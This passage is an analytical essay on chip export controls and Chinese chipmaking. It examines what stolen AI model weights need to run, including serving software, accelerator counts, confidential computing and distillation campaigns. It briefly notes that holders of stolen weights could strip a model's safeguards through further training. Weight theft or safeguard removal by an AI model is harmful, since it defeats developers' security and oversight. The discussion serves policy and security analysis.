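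ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expected about 20% of its sales that year to come from China, so it had reason to say this whether or not it was true. Still, three of the five companies that the bill would cut off by name are the first customers for the new Chinese machines, and a ban would leave them with no choice but to make those machines work.

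China has also had reasons besides the controls to develop its own chipmaking tools. In 2015, four years before the Dutch refusal, its "Made in China 2025" plan set the goal of making EUV machines. American Affairs attributes the current pressure on Chinese toolmakers mainly to competition with the United States in AI and the wish to replace American AI hardware, both of which might have existed under free trade too.

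### What China would have built without controls

Nobody knows how quickly Chinese lithography would have developed without export controls. If SMIC had been free to buy EUV machines from 2019, it would probably have kept ignoring SMEE, and a Chinese EUV machine might have come decades later or never. But China would also have had engineers with years of experience using EUV machines, and perhaps a machine or two to take apart. That knowledge might have helped a Chinese toolmaker as much as the controls did.

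Whether export controls delay China or spur its own industry seems to depend most on the type of machine. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies were already close enough to their foreign rivals that a protected home market could keep them advancing, and the controls have probably delayed China little while helping its toolmakers a good deal. In EUV, the controls have almost certainly delayed China's advanced production by years. They have also prompted a large effort to replace ASML, which has so far produced EUV light but no chips. Immersion DUV falls between these cases, and China stockpiled so many foreign machines that it has hardly begun to feel the delay.

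Purchases by Chinese chipmakers that can still buy from ASML would be better evidence of a competitive Chinese industry than another prototype. SMIC may use a Chinese machine because it fears losing access to foreign ones, or because the government insists. If an unrestricted factory making ordinary chips started buying Chinese lithography machines for their price and quality, the controls would have helped create a real competitor. As long as such factories keep ordering from ASML, the Chinese machines depend on the controls and the state for their customers.

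## What stolen model weights need in order to run

An AI model's weights resemble the compiled program that Sinovel loaded onto its turbines more than the description of a bomb that Klaus Fuchs passed to Soviet intelligence. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can use the model without training it again. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, traces the weights back to large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, which a thief does not have to make.

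Weights are also easier to change than most compiled programs, because someone who has them can alter the model's behaviour with a little further training. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) warns that a foreign customer with the weights and enough hardware could remove a model's safeguards in this way, and that this might be easier than training a powerful model from scratch. But the weights include neither the training data nor the process recipe, so stealing them doesn't give the thief the means to make the next model.

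### What a model needs besides its weights

Stolen weights are useless without the model's *architecture*, which specifies how to calculate with them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes both for its models, so they are called *open-weight* models. Huang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes one with 43 layers and 256 "experts", which are blocks of weights that the model uses six at a time. Developers of closed models usually keep such details secret, so a thief would need to obtain the code that defines the architecture or reconstruct the architecture without it.

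*Serving software* loads the weights, divides the work among chips and queues users' requests. Free programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this for published architectures, but someone would have to adapt them to a secret one. The same model's speed, quality of service and cost can vary widely with the hardware and software that run it, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026).

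The hardware needed to run stolen weights is mainly AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips also need electricity and cooling. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, put the power use of Nvidia's B200 at about 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the data centre's overhead. Sixteen B200s would need about 35 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings could supply.

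### The cost of running a model and of training it

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. To run the model at full speed, accelerator chips need the weights in their own memory. That takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB each (1,000 / 80 = 12.5) or 8 chips with 141 GB each (1,000 / 141 = 7.1).

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that they read or write in one step. Suppose that 50 billion parameters are active for each token. Each costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so

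operations per token = 2 × 50 billion = 100 billion

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same ratio, counting 6hd operations for three blocks of h × d parameters each. If a chip sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, then

tokens per second = (3 × 10^14) / 10^11 = 3,000

A chip can come fairly close to this limit when it reads a prompt, because it can process thousands of tokens together. It writes an answer one token at a time, and before each token it has to fetch the active weights from memory. At one byte each, these weights take up 50 GB. If the memory delivers 3,000 GB a second, the chip can fetch them only 60 times a second, so a single user gets 60 tokens a second, a fiftieth of what the chip's arithmetic speed allows.

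Serving software narrows the gap between memory speed and processor speed by writing answers for many users at once, so that each fetch of weights from memory serves several of them. But different users' tokens need different experts, and a busy system soon has to fetch nearly all 1,000 GB of weights at every step. One chip's memory would take a third of a second to deliver that much, and in that time its processor could do the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens. Fetching and arithmetic therefore take equal time only when about 1,000 conversations run at once. Each conversation also needs working memory for the text so far. Thirteen 80 GB chips, the minimum that can hold the weights, have 40 GB left after loading them, or 40 MB per conversation, so a real service would need more chips.

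Measurements show the same pattern. Huawei's engineers ran the model DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend 910 chips, and each chip read 6,688 tokens a second but wrote only 1,943, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). When they cut the time limit for producing each user's next token from 50 milliseconds to 15, the system had to serve fewer users at once, and each chip wrote just 538 tokens a second.

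Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For 30 trillion tokens of training data,

training operations = 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

At 3 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip would need 3 × 10^10 seconds, or about 950 years. The example is close to a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Neither figure includes failed experiments or the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

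| Chips | Time to train the model | Most tokens per second when running it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 73 years | 39,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | 30 million |

Someone who steals the weights skips the training and needs chips only to run the model. This saves the most time for a thief with few chips. A company with 10,000 chips avoids five weeks of training and the research behind it, while a group with 13 chips gets a model it could never have trained. But the small group can run far fewer copies. On the two measures used for the earlier cases, stolen weights can make the delay to first unit very short but still leave the scale gap large.

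### Accelerators are general-purpose hardware

Libya had to order centrifuges specially for its enrichment plant, and suppliers could ask what they were for. But nobody can tell from an accelerator what its owner will run on it. Running nearly any large model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip bought for a chatbot can also run a stolen model.

AI Frontiers contrasts AI accelerators with 5G networks, where a country that buys Huawei's equipment also has to use Huawei's software. A company that sells accelerators can't dictate which models the buyer trains or runs on them. Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024, and many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips.

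Accelerators are also plentiful, with Huawei alone expected to make about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. A thief doesn't have to own any, because cloud companies rent them out. By late 2025 ByteDance and Alibaba were using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. New American export restrictions have since cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, according to a November 2026 headline listed with Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026). Cloud companies can also check who their customers are and watch how they use the chips.

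### What it costs to move a model between chips

Accelerators from different makers need different software, so engineers who switch makers have to rewrite the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a particular chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is the most mature, and most developers write for it first.

DeepSeek released the V4 models in April 2026, and they soon ran on chips from three makers. The serving software vLLM and SGLang could run them on Nvidia chips on the first day. V4 also ran on AMD's MI355X, but it produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, slower than people read. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster in about a month, mainly by replacing general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip.

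Wrong output may be harder to notice than slow output. Nvidia's own serving software assumed that one dimension of the model was 4,096, but in V4-Pro it is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the software produced invalid text without crashing. Huang had a similar problem with the smaller V4-Flash on the MI250, an older AMD chip. An early version generated about 60 tokens a second but calculated incorrectly, partly because a software library returned blocks of results in the wrong order. The first corrected version generated only about 15. By September 2026, after months of work, one server with four MI250 accelerators generated 89 tokens a second for a single user and 1,327 for 64 users combined.

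Huang found these errors by comparing the results with a trusted calculation. A thief without a correctly running copy to compare with would find such errors harder to locate.

The MI250 also has no circuits for the four-bit numbers in which V4-Flash stores most of its weights. Huang's software converts them as it runs, which takes extra time but doesn't change the stored weights. An incompatible number format therefore slows a model down but doesn't prevent it from running.

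### DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

Huawei worked with DeepSeek before the V4 release and said its Ascend systems were "fully adapted" to running the model, the South China Morning Post reported. Users of the open-source software vLLM Ascend had to wait longer. Its *Release Notes* (2026) list complete V4 support, in a trial release, on 3 June, almost six weeks after the model came out.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how an outside team ran two versions of V4-Flash on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. The larger version, which could also interpret images, took up about 540 GB. The team had to make twelve changes to the serving software and turn off several features meant to speed it up, because they caused errors. The chips still failed often under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and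 restarted it when necessary. The smaller version worked best with about four streams of requests. At six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

Both versions eventually worked correctly, and the larger one matched or beat its reference scores on two standard tests. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that engineering costs more than the chips. Some of the trouble probably came from old software, because the team used version 0.13 of the serving program and complete V4 support arrived only in version 0.20. By October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) described Huawei's software as mature.

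DeepSeek has since done much of the remaining work and released the code publicly. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, its own serving software, which runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In early December it added the code it uses to serve customers on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that users of this service typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. According to Caixin, other Chinese companies can now use the code to run DeepSeek's models equally well on their own Ascend chips. But Science and Technology Daily reports that some parts are missing from the release, including the shared cache of earlier results and the software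 that balances the load between copies of the model.

DeepSeek also compared the Ascend chips with those of a rival it did not name. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives these figures for V4.1 Flash, an updated version of the smaller model:

| Measure | Huawei Ascend | Unnamed rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts (thousand tokens per second per chip) | 26.0 | 77.7 |
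| Writing answers (thousand tokens per second per chip) | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| Typical wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 |
| Revenue per chip per hour (yuan) | 117.9 | 318.1 |

At these rates, someone using Ascend chips would need about 2.4 times as many to write the same amount of text and three times as many to read the same prompts. HardverFokusz.hu is a small trade site, but the waiting time and revenue it reports for the Ascend chips match those in TechNode and Caixin. The prompt-reading speeds are inflated for both chips because DeepSeek's cache already held the results for most of the input.

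Moving a model to Huawei chips takes weeks or months of skilled work and two to three times as many chips, but no new training. That is a much smaller obstacle than copying the Nene's blade alloy or finding uranium. A thief with a closed American model would probably have a harder time than these figures suggest. DeepSeek published its architecture, helped Huawei in advance and, according to Shan and colleagues, designed V4 partly with Ascend chips in mind. A thief would get no such help, though one backed by a government could employ many more engineers than Yu or Huang had.

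Training is harder to move to different chips than inference, the running of a finished model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chips do well at inference but struggle with training. Even so, they can handle some of the further training that a thief might want to do to modify a stolen model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the V4 models' parameters on Ascend 910C chips. In the part of the chip that handles simpler operations, moving data to and from memory took about seven times as long as the calculations. Stolen weights are therefore especially valuable to a country whose chips are better at running models than at training them.

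### Tying weights to particular machines

A developer could try to make the weights useless on any machine but its own. In the most developed method, *confidential computing*, the developer encrypts the weights so that a stolen copy won't run without the key, and keeps the key on a separate server. Before a machine gets the key, its processor has to use a secret built in at the factory to prove that it is an approved chip running approved software. The machine then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even its operator should not be able to read.

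AMSC had encrypted its turbine software too, but Sinovel got round the encryption on machines it controlled. Confidential computing should be harder to defeat because the protection is in the hardware. If it worked perfectly, the key would be a chokepoint that only the developer controlled, and a thief without it could not run the weights on any number of accelerators.

Nvidia has sold chips with a confidential computing mode since the H100. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed confidential computing among the urgent priorities for AI companies. They considered it harder to implement than their other urgent measures, although it had strong support in the industry. It is unclear how much progress the companies have made since then, because they have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

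Nevo and colleagues also proposed a stricter device that would let users run a model but never read its weights. It is modelled on the *hardware security modules* that banks use, which can use a cryptographic key without ever releasing it. The team estimated that developing and installing such defences could take about five years, until around 2029. In late 2026 it is therefore safer to assume that most stolen weights would still run on other machines.

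Even good hardware of this kind would mainly protect the copies that serve customers. Researchers also need to train, test and alter the weights, which is hard to do through a device that only answers requests. For that work, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks. These control access to the weights but don't stop a copy from running elsewhere.

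## How far chip controls limit someone who holds stolen weights, 2022–2026

If a stolen model fits on 13 accelerators, those 13 are enough to run it for a small team. Running it for millions of people takes far more chips, and since October 2022 the United States has limited how many China can get. American officials designed these controls mainly to slow Chinese companies that train their own models, but the controls also limit how many copies of a stolen model someone in China could run.

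### Chip controls from the A100 to rented computing

The rules of October 2022 barred sales to China of accelerators that exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of the links between chips. This ruled out Nvidia's A100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but did arithmetic about as fast. In October 2023 the US government restricted these too and set a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory.

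The 2023 rules held back training much more than running a finished model. The H20 is well suited to running one, because the speed of generating answers depends mostly on memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for this work. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. At 16 chips per copy, or two ordinary servers, those chips could hold more than 90,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model described earlier.

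In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for accelerators worldwide and placed export controls on the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights would have done little to stop theft directly, since thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. It might have helped indirectly if it had led companies to keep fewer copies of the weights in foreign data centres.

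US policy on individual chips changed several times. The government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Later that year, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

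In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported limited deliveries in August. Each buyer's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News adds that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, apparently to create demand for Chinese chips.

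The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with rented chips. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced accelerators to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because officials consider the risk of diversion there unusually high.

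Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so in early December 2026 the rule had not yet ended existing rentals. It also has a threshold of 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equal to roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for 47 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The rule's stated aim explains why the threshold is so high. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), officials want to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.)

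### How many accelerators China has

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. ChinaTalk used this unit to add up China's supply:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
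| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the computing power that Chinese models seemed to need and reached almost the same total, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. The rented chips are the least certain part of the estimate, and none of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing serves Chinese firms.

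The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a much lower Chinese share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. The figures differ mostly because Epoch AI left out smuggled and rented chips and counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each one sold. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth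 of the diverted chips or most of them.

A gap in trade records may also be evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. However, countries' trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons.

Huawei makes most of China's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei would thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6% at the top of the range. David Feith cites an estimate of 1–2% in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, but that figure compares Huawei with all American production.

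Counts of chips make the gap look much smaller. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch AI's figure for the year, so Epoch AI's figure may be a little high. Nvidia's number is puzzling, since Kessler had just told Congress that hardly any H200s had gone to China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted.

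### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Huawei's output depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an accelerator's processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the world market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026.

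Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the source of its memory:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even if the DRAM maker CXMT more than triples the number of wafers it uses for HBM between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

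*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives a much more optimistic account of Chinese memory. It describes LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2026 and has domestic HBM in each of its 40,960 processors. But each processor has only about 32 GB, so the whole machine contains 1.3 million GB, enough for fewer than 14,000 of Huawei's newest Ascends. Although LineShine is good evidence that China can make HBM, it only weakly supports the claim that China can make enough. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source.

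The shortage should affect training more than inference. Epoch AI also compared the companies by the total memory speed of their chips, which matters more for generating answers. By that measure, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The gap would still be huge, but about a third as large as the 2028 gap in arithmetic.

### Espionage, a public service and a successor

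How much a chip shortage matters depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. For a rough comparison using the same trillion-parameter model, suppose that a busy chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, about half the speed Huawei's engineers measured on Ascend 910 chips, and that training a successor takes 100 times as much computing as training the original.

| Use | Chips | Share of 2.8 million |
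|---|---|---|
| 100 copies for spies and hackers | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| A chatbot for 10 million people, writing 5,000 tokens a day for each | 580 | 0.02% |
| An agent for each of 10 million people, writing 60 tokens a second without a break | 600,000 | 21% |
| Training a successor in six months | 190,000 | 7% |

Running a few copies of a stolen model for espionage or hacking takes so few chips that no plausible control could prevent it. One smuggling case in Epoch AI's list, involving a company called Hao Global, covered 1,776 H100s, which according to a plea deal probably reached China. That shipment alone would be enough to run 100 copies. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, those copies could support more than 26,000 agents, each writing 60 tokens a second.

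The chatbot would need several times 580 chips to handle busy hours and process prompts, but even a few thousand is a small number for a large Chinese cloud company. Exposure might be a bigger obstacle, because the American owner could test a public service and perhaps recognise its own model, as AMSC's technicians found their software in Sinovel's turbines.

*Agents*, models that work through long tasks by themselves, need far more chips per user than chatbots do. A person can read only so much chatbot output in a day, but an agent writing 60 tokens a second produces 5.2 million tokens a day, about a thousand times as much as the chatbot user receives. Serving 10 million such agents would take a fifth of all the chips in ChinaTalk's estimate, and those chips are already in use for other work. A company that could spare 140,000 chips could run agents for about 2.3 million people. If agents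 do more of the work in an economy, the number of chips will matter more, and a stolen model will be worth less to a country that has few chips.

Scale can matter in hacking too. An attacker who needs one flaw in one network can manage with a few copies of the model. But if the defenders can run 25 times as many agents to look for the same flaws, they may find and fix many of them before the attacker finds them.

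The controls have the most effect on training a successor, even though China could seemingly spare 7% of its chip stock. The chips have to work together over fast links, but China's stock is spread over many owners and countries. Developers also need chips for the many smaller experiments they run before a large training run. The Chinese chips in the stock are also poorly suited to training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* also finds that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training. Chinese companies had passed half of the domestic AI chip market by July 2026, but Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia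 still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China, possibly in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs because of communication delays. That seems too pessimistic, because a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre, where a slow connection to China hardly matters. If rented chips are useful for large training runs, the November 2026 rule on them could do more to slow the training of a successor model than to stop anyone running stolen weights.

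### How soon a stolen model goes out of date

Stolen weights keep working indefinitely, but their advantage over freely available models may last only months. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP gives an example from cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. In September, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools.

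Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had about five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at this task. If getting the stolen model working on different chips had taken two months, three would have been left, which is long enough for many espionage operations but short for building a business. The comparison covers only one skill, though, and Zhipu's model might have lagged much further in others.

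Hackers may not need a stolen model. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

The Soviet Union could keep using its copy of the American bomb for years, but its copies of American chips were soon obsolete. AI models also become obsolete quickly, so a thief who wants to stay level with the leading developers has to steal again every few months, risking discovery each time. Training successors to the stolen model would avoid repeated theft, but it takes far more chips than running the model.

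### Distillation without the weights

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Unlike stealing the weights, this requires only access to the service, which an ordinary customer can buy.

In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that since late 2024 the companies had collected billions of tokens from these models through millions of requests. According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and cut their costs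 by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies also believe that the Chinese government probably knew.

The House report goes further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It also finds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models.

According to the agencies' advisory, the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both came out months after R1's release in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The discrepancy does not undermine the accusation as a whole, but it is a reason for caution about the advisory's lists of models.

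Billions of tokens is a small amount of training data. Ten billion would be about 0.03% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Good answers from a stronger model may improve a model far more per token than ordinary text, especially at reasoning and tool use, but they replace only part of the training. A company that distils still needs the chips to train its own large model. Chip controls should therefore limit distillation more than the use of finished weights.

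To discourage distillation, the agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. This resembles Weiss's 1982 plan to let the Soviet Union acquire faulty chips, and it has a similar weakness because the owner has to identify the right customers. An honest user who asks unusual questions might get altered answers too.

The advisory and the House finding both concern copied outputs, so neither is evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. A lack of public cases would be only weak evidence that no theft had occurred, because a company might never notice that someone had copied its files, or could notice and have good reasons to keep quiet.

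### Whether the controls discourage theft

Feith argues that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI, because companies with more computing can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. He is writing about chip controls in general, but his argument also implies that they make stolen weights less useful. A country that runs a stolen model on a seventh of the world's chips cannot get as much from it as the country it was stolen from. This is convincing for running agents and training successor models, but much less so for espionage, because a seventh of the world's chips is thousands of times more than a thief needs for that.

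The controls may also make theft more attractive. Epoch AI found that tighter rules increased the incentive to smuggle chips. Similar reasoning applies to weights, because a company that lacks the chips to train a leading model gains more by stealing one than a company that could have trained its own. The agencies' advisory gives this some support by attributing DeepSeek's distillation partly to a wish to reduce its computing and research costs. But copying is cheaper than research even for a company with plenty of chips, so DeepSeek would have had that motive without any controls, and nobody has measured how much the controls added to it.

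Chip controls might lead more people to attempt theft while reducing what a successful thief can do. Whether the United States gains overall depends largely on which use of stolen weights it fears most. The controls help considerably against the risk that China will match American AI across its whole economy, but they are a poor substitute for protecting the weights if the main worry is hackers having a few copies.

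A more sceptical view is that better engineering will make the controls matter less. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a January 2026 study, finds little evidence that the controls will cause a lasting performance gap, and cites DeepSeek's success with a few thousand H800s. Smaller models are also improving, and Huang's work with V4-Flash showed that a capable one can already run on a server with four old accelerators. If they keep improving, a thief will need even fewer chips for each copy.

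But the same improvements are available to companies that have more chips. Epoch AI says that methods that save memory would help Nvidia as well as Huawei. If a new method halves the computing power an agent needs, a country with seven times as many chips can still run seven times as many agents. Efficiency would make the controls irrelevant only for tasks where extra copies stop being useful, and few people expect that to happen soon in research or software development.
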